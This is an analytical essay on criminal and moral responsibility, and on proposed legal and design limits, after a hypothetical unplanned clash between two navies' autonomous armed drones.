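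He also thinks critics exaggerate the problem of "many hands", in which so many people help to build and use a weapon that none of them seems responsible. He argues that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew what the weapon could do. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know it could do this, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. However, the Rome Statute's purpose requirement would probably protect the programmer, and if the officer committed no crime, it is unclear what crime the programmer aided.

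Marta Bo, who led the 2022 SIPRI study, replied to Heller in May 2025. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because armed forces mostly use humans and machines together. She cites a press report on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets. A source in the report described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or mechanical. The comparison also lacks good statistics on human targeting errors.

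Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise a system or who take foreseeable risks with it. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon. She also warns that courts might blame the wrong person. After some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

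Heller is right about the original drones case. Human crews who fought the same clash and sank only uncrewed naval craft would not have committed a war crime either. But his question about frequency doesn't account for scale. Gaeta quotes Scharre's point that a software flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system, so one unpunishable mistake could recur across a fleet. And when two fleets interact, both may work as intended, so there may be no error to count on either side.

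Jain, by contrast, argues that if nobody had a guilty mind in the remaining cases, criminal punishment may be inappropriate, and victims should instead hold the warring parties responsible. For the ferry passengers' families, that would mean a claim by their government against State B, or compensation through a scheme like Crootof's war torts. Neither would deter individual commanders as the risk of prison might.

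Bo's risk-based approach would be a deterrent, but it must carefully define what a commander has to find out. If the law punished only risks that commanders knew about, a commander could avoid liability by not reading a system's test report. A rule that also covered risks they should have known about would remove that incentive, but it would make negligence a war crime, which neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute does for the person who launches an attack.

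## Moral responsibility for an outcome nobody chose

A person can deserve blame for something that no court could punish, so the moral question remains open even though no one can be convicted in the drones case. Part of that question is whether the fighting was justified, which just war theory, a moral tradition much older than the UN Charter, addresses. The other part is whether anyone is to blame. Many philosophers think autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps, situations in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it.

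### Just war criteria without a decision

*The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) lists six conditions for starting a just war: just cause, right intention, legitimate authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. Some depend mainly on the situation. A state that has been attacked has a just cause whether or not anyone has thought about it. But legitimate authority, right intention and last resort seem to presuppose that somebody decides to fight.

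Legitimate authority means that the right body, usually a state that represents its citizens, must make the decision to go to war. Phillips justifies this requirement with the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji's argument that both the people in whose name a state fights and the people the war is meant to benefit should be able to veto it. Neither group can do so if the war starts before anyone knows about it.

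Right intention means fighting for the just cause and not, for example, for conquest or revenge. State B's government had no purpose towards State A when its drones fired the missiles. Last resort means that fighting is wrong if diplomacy or some other less violent method would achieve the just cause, so somebody must have compared the options.

Phillips tests the requirement of legitimate authority on an ideal case. In peacetime, a state sets up an autonomous system to watch for threats from armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent threat, determines that diplomacy could not stop it, and attacks with as little killing as possible. Phillips asks who went to war. Because the government did not know about the attack, he concludes that the system violates the authority requirement even though everything went well. He thinks a machine could check for peaceful alternatives,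 perhaps more reliably than people do, so he does not object on grounds of last resort.

Phillips rejects the obvious reply, that the state authorised the system in advance, for two reasons. The first is that some defenders of these weapons want them to enforce the law impartially, regardless of a nation's political will. This does not apply to State B, whose navy only wanted to protect its drones. His second reason, that nobody can veto the attack, is stronger. A parliament could in theory veto the drones' standing instruction before they sail, but only if it knows what the instruction is. Even then, a government that lets its drones return fire has authorised at most a skirmish, not a war.

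Dropping the requirement of legitimate authority would not help State B, because its drones could probably have moved away and nobody considered whether they should. Phillips mentions Cécile Fabre's view that philosophers should drop the requirement, since a war that meets the other conditions is not unjust merely because the wrong body started it.

If the just war criteria are conditions on a choice, an exchange of fire that nobody chose is neither just nor unjust. This seems right about the opening minutes, but about very little else. Once the two governments learn of the clash, each has to choose whether to go on fighting, and all six conditions apply to that choice. Each may sincerely believe that it has a just cause, since each can see itself as the victim. But the condition of last resort should usually stop them both, because neither has yet asked the other what happened.

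Sending out the drones was also a choice. Some philosophers have proposed *jus ante bellum*, a further branch of just war theory on how states may prepare for war. Regan and Davidovic, who apply it to weapons that use AI, mention Harry van der Linden's suggestion that states must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of resorting to force unjustly. State B's instruction to fire on anything that shot towards its drones was such a preparation, and it can be wrong because it created a needless risk, even if the clash itself was not an unjust war.

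### The responsibility-gap argument

Applied to the drones case, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they intended it, foresaw it or neglected to take the care they should have taken.
2. Nobody intended or foresaw the exchange between the drones.
3. Nobody was neglectful.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the exchange.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sets out and challenges a broader version of the argument, that the weapons are unethical because ethical warfare requires us to be able to hold somebody responsible.

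The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about civilian machines. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, because the operator knows from the manual what to expect. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. Machines that learn during use do not fit this arrangement, because they change their own rules after leaving the factory. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no one in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias also points out that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He thinks society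 must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own. He argues that the designers are not responsible because they built it to act in ways they could not predict, that the commander is not responsible because he could not control its choice, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. Yet he thinks the least we owe to people we kill in war is that somebody should be responsible for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who and why. He accepts that ordinary accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this the typical result.

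Neither argument fits the drones case very well. State B's drones followed fixed instructions, so their operator would be responsible under Matthias's rule for ordinary machines. Sparrow says weapons that merely pursue a target without further control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He is also concerned with deaths, and nobody died in this case. If there is a responsibility gap here, it comes from the interaction of two fleets that were each predictable on their own.

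Another of Matthias's examples is closer to the navies' situation. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. The navies also had a poor view and no way to react in time. But unlike the technician, who had no control over the delay or the hole, State B's navy chose to send out drones that would open fire without human approval.

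### Foresight and neglect

The premise about foresight is true only of this particular encounter. Nobody foresaw it, but people could still foresee that kind of event. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) compares autonomous weapons to learner drivers and child soldiers. An adult who lets a learner drive off alone is negligent, and is responsible for the crash even without knowing where it would happen. Commanders who arm children are responsible for what the children do. Likewise, those who deploy a weapon that is not quite competent for its task are responsible for its unjust killings.

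The comparison needs some adjustment, because the drones were competent at the task their makers set, but their makers had left something out of it. If Deeks is right that navies should now expect such encounters, the people who sent the drones out can still be to blame for taking the risk.

Suppose a third navy deploys identical drones with identical instructions, and they never meet anyone. If leaders are to blame for the decision to deploy, that navy's leaders are as much to blame as State B's, although nothing happened. Many people would hesitate to say so, but the alternative, making blame depend on where the drones happened to be, seems worse. State B may still owe more than the third navy does, because it has harm to repair.

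Whether anyone was neglectful depends on how much care they owed. Simpson and Müller use the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, its cost and the people who would suffer if it failed. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and the inspector probably is too. But if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap".

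The tolerance level for armed drones includes the range of encounters they should get through without starting a fight. Encounters with a rival's drones in contested waters are to be expected, like heavy trucks on a bridge, and are not rare like a 300-year flood. If the specification left them out, whoever wrote it was neglectful, and that may have been an admiral rather than an engineer. Simpson and Müller say that an engineer who builds a bridge to the legal standard, and could not be expected to know that the standard is too low, may be free of blame, and that the public authorities are then responsible. An engineer in State B who had no reason to doubt the navy's specification would have a similar excuse.

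If no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, the premise about neglect could be true, and nobody would be to blame. So the argument is sound for some unplanned exchanges, but probably not for the drone case as Deeks describes it.

It can be hard to tell which kind of exchange has occurred. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient who hallucinates after taking a malaria drug does not show that the drug is worse than it should be. Regulators need to know how many people took it. Likewise, a single clash, such as the one in Deeks's malfunction scenario, does not prove that a navy was careless. Drones are harder to assess than drugs because their rate of dangerous clashes depends on which rival they meet. State A's drones might be very safe near one navy and very dangerous near another.

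### Responsibility without blame

Even if nobody is to blame for an exchange, somebody may be responsible for it in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability and causality as well as blameworthiness. Two proposals use this distinction.

One proposal, which Chomanski (2023) discusses in *A Moral Bind?*, comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They would let armed forces use an autonomous weapon only if a person has already accepted responsibility for any of its actions that nobody could foresee. They call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes that nothing unexpected will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does. The person must know the risks. Nobody can order a person to accept this responsibility, and it cannot simply come with a job. Taddeo and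 Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal systems, because with a lethal one the volunteer would be gambling with other people's lives.

They classify systems by purpose, so a drone meant only to disable other drones could count as non-lethal even if one of its missiles later killed somebody. State B's drones are a doubtful case because their instruction covered anything that shot towards them, with no exception for crewed vessels.

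The main difficulty is that a commander's promise to take the blame cannot change what they knew or did. If they could not have foreseen the exchange, blaming them because they volunteered looks like scapegoating, even though they agreed to it. The promise makes more sense as a commitment to answer for the result, for example by explaining it to the victims or resigning. It could also do some good beforehand, since a commander who will have to answer for anything the drones do has a strong reason to ask what they do when they meet other drones. But an officer whose career depends on the admiral may not feel free to refuse to make the promise.

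The other proposal does not require a volunteer. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) addresses harms that arise from actions that are each morally neutral. Floridi points out that if Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. Similarly, State A meant to warn off jammers and State B meant to protect its drones, but neither meant to cause a battle. An ethics based only on intentions therefore cannot account for the harm.

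Floridi starts from the harm and works backwards:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Find the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default.
4. Change what the agents do, and repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi takes the idea from neural networks, which engineers train by passing the error in the output back through all the connections that produced it. He excuses agents who can show that they played no part. His aim is to prevent harm, not to punish anyone, and he expects people to restrain themselves and each other if they all know the rule in advance. He admits that the rule will sometimes be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm.

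After the drones case, both navies and the engineers who wrote the drones' responses would have a duty to help prevent a second clash, regardless of who had been careless. This duty is useful because it can begin at once, while an inquiry into fault might take years or never finish. But it does not settle who is to blame. If State B's admiral ignored a warning, helping to rewrite the instructions afterwards does not make up for that.

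### When each deployment is defensible but the pair is not

The case is harder if neither state was careless. State A might reason that State B already has armed drones in the area, that unarmed drones would be defenceless, and that sending sailors instead would put lives at risk. State B might reason the same way about State A. Each could be right, given what the other is doing, yet the two fleets together endanger both states and every passing ship.

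Heather Roff saw part of this problem. Phillips reports that she counts an arms race in autonomous weapons among the harms in her proportionality test. Phillips replies that the countries able to build such weapons are mostly large, stable democracies, whose oversight will prevent rash use. But oversight within each country does not solve the problem, since committees in State A and State B could each approve a deployment that was reasonable given the other's.

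The risk is also hard to divide between the states. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a clash will hit a passing ship if both fleets are armed, and no chance if either is unarmed. Either state could then remove the whole risk by disarming its fleet, so each makes a difference of one percentage point. Those differences add up to two points, but the total risk is only one, so there is no obvious way to give each state its own share.

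The risk rises with the number of navies. Six navies form 15 pairs, and if each pair independently has a 1 per cent chance of such an accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent. A seventh navy with equally good drones adds six pairs and raises the chance to about 19 per cent.

One way to approach a joint harm is to ask whether the group that caused it is itself an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and can control which one it takes. A government can meet these conditions, but State A and State B together cannot because they have no shared way of making decisions. On this view, each state must answer for its own deployment, including how well it allowed for the other's, and engineers must answer for their own work and for whether they reported any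 dangers they noticed. If the states and engineers all did this properly, nobody would be responsible for the combined outcome.

Floridi's approach does cover the combination. He illustrates it with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. When a third joined a pair, the court held in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, up to three boats were allowed to moor side by side in a river. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court held only the fourth responsible, because correcting the situation was much harder for the other three.

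The two navies resemble the cyclists in that either could change an instruction. But the cyclists could see each other, whereas the navies did not know there was anything to correct until their drones met. The comparison becomes much closer after the first clash, because both navies then know about the danger. Each state would then have to remove it without waiting for the other. An engineer's duty would depend on what they could change, since Floridi allows responsibility to vary with the ability to avoid the outcome.

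Floridi concedes that his rule may make careful people too careful, while reckless ones take advantage of them. A careful cyclist, for example, might stop riding next to anyone. This objection is serious for navies, because a careful navy might leave the strait to its rival. Floridi's remedies include incentives and extra responsibility for the reckless, but nobody has the authority to impose these on two hostile states.

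A third approach starts with the people in danger. Simpson and Müller argue that it matters more that the weapons distribute risk fairly than that someone is responsible for every death. The passengers on a ferry from State C gain nothing from either fleet and never agreed to the risk. That alone does not make the risk wrong, because a ban on all such risks would also stop many ordinary activities. But somebody has to justify the size of the risk to the passengers. State A cannot do this by saying that its drones are harmless on their own, because the passengers face the risk from both fleets at once. Its engineers would have to design for waters that contain foreign drones and be honest about what they could not test.

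In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues use a framework from climate policy that treats such combinations as normal. Risks can compound, when several factors act together, or cascade, when one sets off the next, as happened in the drones case. The acceptable level of risk depends partly on what the affected community is willing to bear. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of all the interested parties to set that level, but they acknowledge that the community is much harder to identify internationally than within one country. The governments of State A and State B might accept a risk that the ferry's passengers would refuse.

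The risk-based approach most convincingly explains what is wrong with the pair of deployments. Together they put more risk on outsiders than anyone has justified to them. The approach does not settle which state should give way, but Floridi's rule helps with that, at least when the remedy requires little sacrifice. State A would lose little by no longer treating jamming as a reason to shoot, so it should make that change whatever State B does. Disarming its whole fleet might leave it open to attack, and it is much less clear that State A owes this to anyone while State B stays armed.

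### Whether the gap is special to machines

Some philosophers reply that none of this is unique to autonomous weapons. Bridges and drugs also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, and Heller made a similar point about soldiers' honest mistakes. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, adds that soldiers and combat dogs are opaque too, but can still be reliable. It also discusses missiles that home in on the strongest source of radio waves and cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. If someone fires such a missile where both are present and it hits the civilian one, the missile has behaved predictably and the user has been negligent.

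This is right about blame. Blame in the drones case depends on whether somebody took an unreasonable risk and whether they should have known better, and people asked both questions long before there were computers. Joint harms are not new either. Floridi's own example is the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a harmless amount from a shared resource and together ruin it.

However, a regulator can usually inspect the whole of a bridge, whereas nobody can inspect both fleets. Crewed navies have the same problem, because it comes from rivalry rather than from machines. But people in a crew may stop, as Arkhipov did, and if they carry on, we can ask them why. Without a crew, more depends on the care that people take before the drones leave port.

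According to the same article, a dog may be easy for its owner to predict and impossible for a stranger. The example is meant to show that reliability depends on the user, but it also fits the drones case rather well. Two owners may each know how their own dog behaves and still have no idea what will happen when the dogs meet. Most people think an owner in that position should keep the dog on a lead.

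## Proposed limits on the design and use of the systems

The many proposals for limiting armed drones act at different points. Some would make it less likely that two fleets meet. Others would change how a drone responds to another drone, pause an exchange that has already begun, or limit what happens afterwards. To prevent the sinking in the drones case, a limit has to block at least one step in the escalation from sonar to jamming, warning shots and missiles.

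Leys proposes four rules aimed directly at escalation. He intends them for crises, meaning periods of tension and increased military activity before either side has launched an armed attack. The treaty proposals are much better known, but they mainly aim to protect civilians and soldiers during war. Deeks's checks before deployment, such as trials against an adversarial system, could help a navy learn which limits its drones need.

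### Restrictions on targets, place and time

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose behavior their users cannot understand, predict and explain and those that target people, and restrict all the others. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

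Neither ban would affect the drones case, because each fleet was predictable to its own navy and attacked only machines. For the remaining weapons, the treaty would spell out the limits on area, running time and number of strikes that, according to the ICRC, humanitarian law already requires. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. If a person could not feasibly supervise a weapon and switch it off, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

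State B's drones already satisfied the conditions on targets and civilians. Limits on area and duration would have made the encounter less likely. If each fleet were at sea on one day in five, chosen independently, both would be there on only one day in 25. In a crisis, however, both navies would want their drones out at the same time, and the overlap could rise to one day in five. Limits on duration also leave gaps in the patrol, and a rival that learns the timetable can wait for them.

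The limit on the number of strikes is promising because it caps the damage without anyone having to intervene, but how much damage it allows depends on how the treaty counts strikes. If each of State B's drones could strike once, they could still sink a fleet as large as their own, but if State B's whole fleet could strike only once before a person renewed its permission, State A would lose one drone. A rival could exploit a fleet-wide cap by sending a cheap decoy to use up the permitted strike and then attacking.

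Supervision could stop the escalation earlier, at the warning shots or the missiles, but only if the supervisor is in contact with the drones and has time to act. The exception for cases where supervision is not feasible would probably cover a long underwater patrol. A mechanism that disables a drone at the end of its mission would not help in an exchange of fire during the mission.

### What the expert group's elements contain

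The expert group that produced the 2026 definition of lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols regulate particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a set of non-binding "elements of an instrument" for a possible agreement. In November the treaty's members allowed two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

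The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft that states were working with, restates the main rules of humanitarian law, prohibits weapons that cannot comply with them, and lists measures for human control, testing and accountability. It does not mention escalation, the UN Charter or encounters between opposing automated systems.

Its closest provision is a paragraph on "unintended engagements", under which states should reduce the risk of these by giving their personnel understandable interfaces, clear guidance and training. The sinking of State A's drones was an unintended engagement in the ordinary sense of the words. But even if State B's personnel had had excellent training and a clear display, the drones would still have fired before anyone could look at it.

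The draft also prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The reference to IHL narrows the prohibition, because humanitarian law does not require an attacker to limit the risk of starting a war. State B's navy would satisfy it because the navy could anticipate that its missiles would sink armed drones in empty water.

The paragraph on testing is more promising because it calls for realistic simulations of how the weapon will perform in operational environments, and a navy could reasonably include foreign drones in those simulations. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the July 2026 version referred to realistic and variable environments. A sentence requiring trials against other automated weapons would fit there.

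Later changes mostly made the text narrower. The ICRC complained that the July version lacked a ban on weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair did so because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

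The chair presented the adopted elements the following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The presentation covered the definition, the prohibitions and other rules of humanitarian law, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not escalation between states. The chair said the purpose of human control was to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The wording in the December draft was international law, "in particular IHL", which left some room for the Charter's ban on force. The newer phrase leaves much less room, because it refers only to law applicable in armed conflict and the drones case begins in peacetime.

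The next two years of work will probably stay within humanitarian law too. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president describes the task as clarifying which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which ones states can regulate. Two navies could follow all of the elements as they stand and still lose a fleet the way State A did.

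### Whether the law requires human control

If an officer had to approve every shot, the escalation in the drones case would end as soon as one officer refused. Campaigners and many governments want the law to require human control, but it is not yet clear whether the law already does or what such a requirement would involve.

Humanitarian law places duties on people, and the ICRC argues that the law's rules on attacks presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. This supports some human control over the weapon but does not establish that a person must approve each strike. The ICRC itself accepts that users of autonomous weapons will not choose the specific target.

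The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure the weapons comply with the law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter that follows the talks, describes an earlier revision in which the chair moved this idea from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move suggests that states did not agree that existing law already requires human control.

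States also disagreed on the wording. The peace organisation WILPF reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The adopted elements refer to control and human judgement. Russia accepts that human control is important but says each state should choose its forms and methods.

The phrase may require little, judging by Türkiye's statement on the day of adoption, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript. Türkiye understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to demand constant direct control. It also said that the control measures allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters a person authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection", which fits State B's drones fairly well.

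Other states may read the elements more strictly. But a requirement of human control would stop the exchange only if it applied at the moment of response. A person's approval of the general instruction months earlier would not interrupt the exchange. Control at the moment of response is slow, however, and needs a communication link that a rival can jam. If the drones must hold their fire when the link fails, jamming becomes an easy way to stop them from firing. If they may fire without approval when it fails, jamming removes the human from the decision.

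Approval can also become a formality. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines a system that warns commanders of Russian tanks entering the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several responses. With only minutes to decide and no way to verify the report, the commanders might just follow the system. An officer watching State B's drones would have a better chance of judging well, because the drones carry no crew who could die while the officer hesitated.

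### Absorbing the first blow

Under Leys's main rule, a swarm of autonomous weapons in a crisis could return fire only after it had actually been hit, unless waiting would endanger human life. The rule changes how the machine responds, so it does not depend on an officer being in contact with the swarm.

Leys illustrates the proposed limit with a swarm of aerial drones patrolling a disputed border. A missile battery's radar locks onto them, and the swarm calculates that an incoming missile will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of its members. The drones may take evasive action, but they may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has detonated. Nobody would ask a human pilot to wait, but a swarm can lose some members and continue its mission. Leys adds that machines cannot "die heroically, dramatically", as the strategist Thomas Schelling said soldiers can, so their loss puts less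 pressure on a government to retaliate.

The rule would have prevented the sinking, because State A's warning shots hit nothing and State B's drones would have had no permission to launch. It might also have stopped State A from firing the warning shots, because jamming is not a blow. However, Leys words the rule as a limit on anticipatory self-defence, and State A could argue that a warning shot is not self-defence. A navy that wanted to prevent warning shots too would have to extend the rule to cover them.

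Requiring a state to wait for a hit before responding would also make several of the legal problems easier. A sunk drone is better evidence of an attack than a machine's prediction of one. A state that waits is much less likely to defend itself against an attack that never happened, and it can match its response to real damage. The delay also gives people a little time to intervene.

Leys thinks the rule would reduce a swarm's fighting strength only marginally. That is plausible if the swarm loses 5 drones out of 100. But an enemy who knows the rule will fire many missiles at once. If it fires 60, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a drone, the expected loss is 48 drones before the swarm can respond. The enemy could also send its own craft very close, knowing that they are safe until they shoot. If the swarm has only three or four drones, the first attack might decide the battle.

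The exception for human life creates a different weakness. If State B's drones were escorting a crewed ship, they could fire before anything hit them, and they would again depend on recognising an attack correctly, as the crew of the *Vincennes* had to. The exception is hard to avoid because few governments would program a weapon to let sailors die, but the rule then gives least protection where a mistake could kill the most people. A rival could also feign an attack on the crewed ship to make the drones shoot first.

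The rule also does not cover what happens after the first hit. If one of State A's warning shots had gone astray and destroyed a drone, State B's fleet could have returned fire. State A's fleet would then have been hit too, and could have fired back. If two swarms follow the rule, neither will deliberately start an exchange of fire, but an accident could still start one.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker would address that weakness because it acts on an exchange already under way. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes one for the battlefield, modeled on stock market trading halts.

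Its version uses an "escalation metric", a number that rises as more combatants join, new fronts open and the sides use more kinds of weapon. An arms treaty would require every state to build a circuit breaker based on this metric into its autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If the metric rose too fast, the systems would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could still see what was happening.

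The main difficulty, which the centre acknowledges, is that two navies have no equivalent of the exchange, which records every trade and can halt all trading. Each navy would calculate the metric from its own sensors, and they might disagree about how many drones were present or whether a shot was a warning. If State A's breaker tripped and State B's did not, State A's drones would stop shooting while State B's continued.

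A neutral body is possible in theory, but states are unlikely to give an outsider the power to switch off their weapons. The body would need that power, along with live data from both fleets, to trip a breaker during a drone clash, and an enemy that hacked it could disarm one or both sides. The centre cites the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for cooperation, but that organisation inspects sites and samples, so it has days or weeks to do its work.

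The proposed metric would also detect the escalation in the drones case very late, because the number of combatants and fronts stayed the same and the first lasting damage came with the missiles. A breaker that tripped then could prevent a wider battle, for example by keeping other fleets out, but State A's drones would already be gone.

The centre concedes that a state might achieve its goals through steps too small to trip the breaker. It suggests a metric that detects subtler aggression and a right for defenders to respond in proportion. That right would weaken the pause, since both states in the drones case would have called themselves defenders. An attacker could also trip the breaker deliberately with a burst of activity in one place and then move crewed forces, which the pause would not cover.

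A navy could install a simpler circuit breaker without a treaty. For example, its drones might fire once and then hold fire until an officer gave permission to continue. This would end a feedback loop, because a loop needs two participants. In an escalation ladder, State A's breaker would have to trip before the first warning shot, because once that shot was fired, State B's missiles would follow even if State A then held fire.

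### Telling the drones whether there is a war

Leys proposes two more safeguards for weapons that lose contact with their commanders. He has in mind the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which British and American troops fought without knowing that negotiators had already signed a peace treaty. An autonomous submarine that was out of contact could likewise attack after a ceasefire.

The first safeguard is what Leys calls a "jus ad bellum switch", a setting that indicates whether hostilities exist. An autonomous submarine that met an enemy destroyer could torpedo it in wartime, but in peacetime could fire only if the destroyer posed a threat that met Webster's strict formula for self-defence. The navy would operate the switch through its most resilient communications. Leys suggests very low frequency radio, which carries too little data to steer a submarine but enough to signal that a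 war has ended.

The other safeguard is a timer. If the submarine went a set period, such as 72 hours, without confirmation that hostilities were continuing, it would return to its peacetime setting. Leys calls this an "auto-off" switch, though the submarine would only stop hunting for targets and could still defend itself.

Neither safeguard would have helped State A. No war was under way, so both fleets would already have been in their peacetime setting, and State B's drones would have fired because that setting required them to return fire. The safeguards determine when the peacetime rules apply, so their value in a crisis depends on how restrained those rules are.

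Leys would like the weapon to be able to report an armed attack to its commanders, which would help them. But the switch could even make matters worse if the navy let such a report change the whole fleet's setting automatically. One of State B's drones could then classify a warning shot as an attack and switch every other drone to its war setting. Only a person should be able to turn the switch to war.

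Both safeguards create a military risk because a weapon may hold back when it could lawfully attack. A rival could cause this by forging a peace signal or by blocking communications for three days. A false war signal would be more dangerous. Leys replies that a military unable to secure its basic communications is unlikely to win anyway, and that navies already solve a similar problem when they send nuclear launch codes to submarines. He also points out that holding back does not break the law, whereas fighting on after a ceasefire may. This is a good argument for the timer, although 72 hours still allows up to three days of fighting after the peace.

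### The orange box

Leys's last rule would require an autonomous weapon to preserve the data behind a decision to fire in anticipatory self-defence and send it to a friendly system before firing. He names the rule after aircraft flight recorders. In his example, a Harpy destroys a school because Hamas has placed a targeting radar on the roof, and the recording could show an adjudicator that the radar was there.

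This rule applies after the decision to fire, so it would not have prevented the sinking. If State A had extended it to warning shots, its government would at least have had data from its lost drones and might have recognised the pattern of responses before ordering a retaliatory strike. How much this helps in court depends on the other side's records and on secrecy, as discussed under the law of state responsibility.

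The rule has greater drawbacks under water than in the air. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries data slowly and can reveal a drone's position. A rival that learned to recognise the transmission would get a warning just before each shot. It could also jam the link, and the drone would then have to hold its fire or break the rule.

Leys adds that shared data would help a swarm deal with hacking. If one drone's reports did not match what its neighbours observed, the neighbours could identify it as compromised and destroy it. This seems unwise near a foreign fleet, because if State A's drones fired a missile at one of their own, State B's drones could easily mistake it for an attack.

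### Human control over nuclear launch

Human control is least controversial for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments and create no treaty obligations.

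Requiring a human decision before any nuclear launch would not affect any step in the drones case. In a longer escalation, it would prevent an automated exchange from leading to a nuclear launch that nobody chose. The requirement for Arkhipov's consent worked this way on the submarine B-59.

The 2022 commitment is better worded than the 2024 one because it also covers the information on which leaders base their decisions. Leys recounts an incident from the mid-1950s in which an American warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch. A president who must approve every launch could still approve one because of a false warning like this. Human control over the final order therefore requires people who can question the warning and enough time for them to do so.

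The commitments also do not cover conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones. If State A's drones had been protecting a submarine that carried its nuclear missiles, the sudden loss of the drones could have looked like the start of an attack on the submarine. State A's leaders would still have controlled the decision about how to respond, but they would have made it under pressure, in an emergency created by an exchange between machines.

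### If only one navy adopts a limit

A limit is much more useful if it works without the rival's cooperation. The table assumes that everything else in the drones case stays the same.

| Limit | Only State A adopts it | Only State B adopts it | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the first blow | Stops the chain after the jamming, if the rule covers warning shots | Stops the chain before the missiles | Firing on a false or minor threat |
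| Human approval of each shot | Stops the chain if the officer refuses the warning shots | Stops the chain if the officer refuses the missiles | Unintended or unlawful fire |
| One strike per fleet, then human permission | No effect, as one warning shot is enough | One drone sunk at most | Runaway exchanges |
| Treaty-style circuit breaker | Little effect | Might reduce the losses | Spread of the fighting |
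| Limits on area and duration | Meeting less likely | Meeting less likely | Harm to civilians |
| War switch and timer | No effect | No effect | Fighting after a ceasefire |
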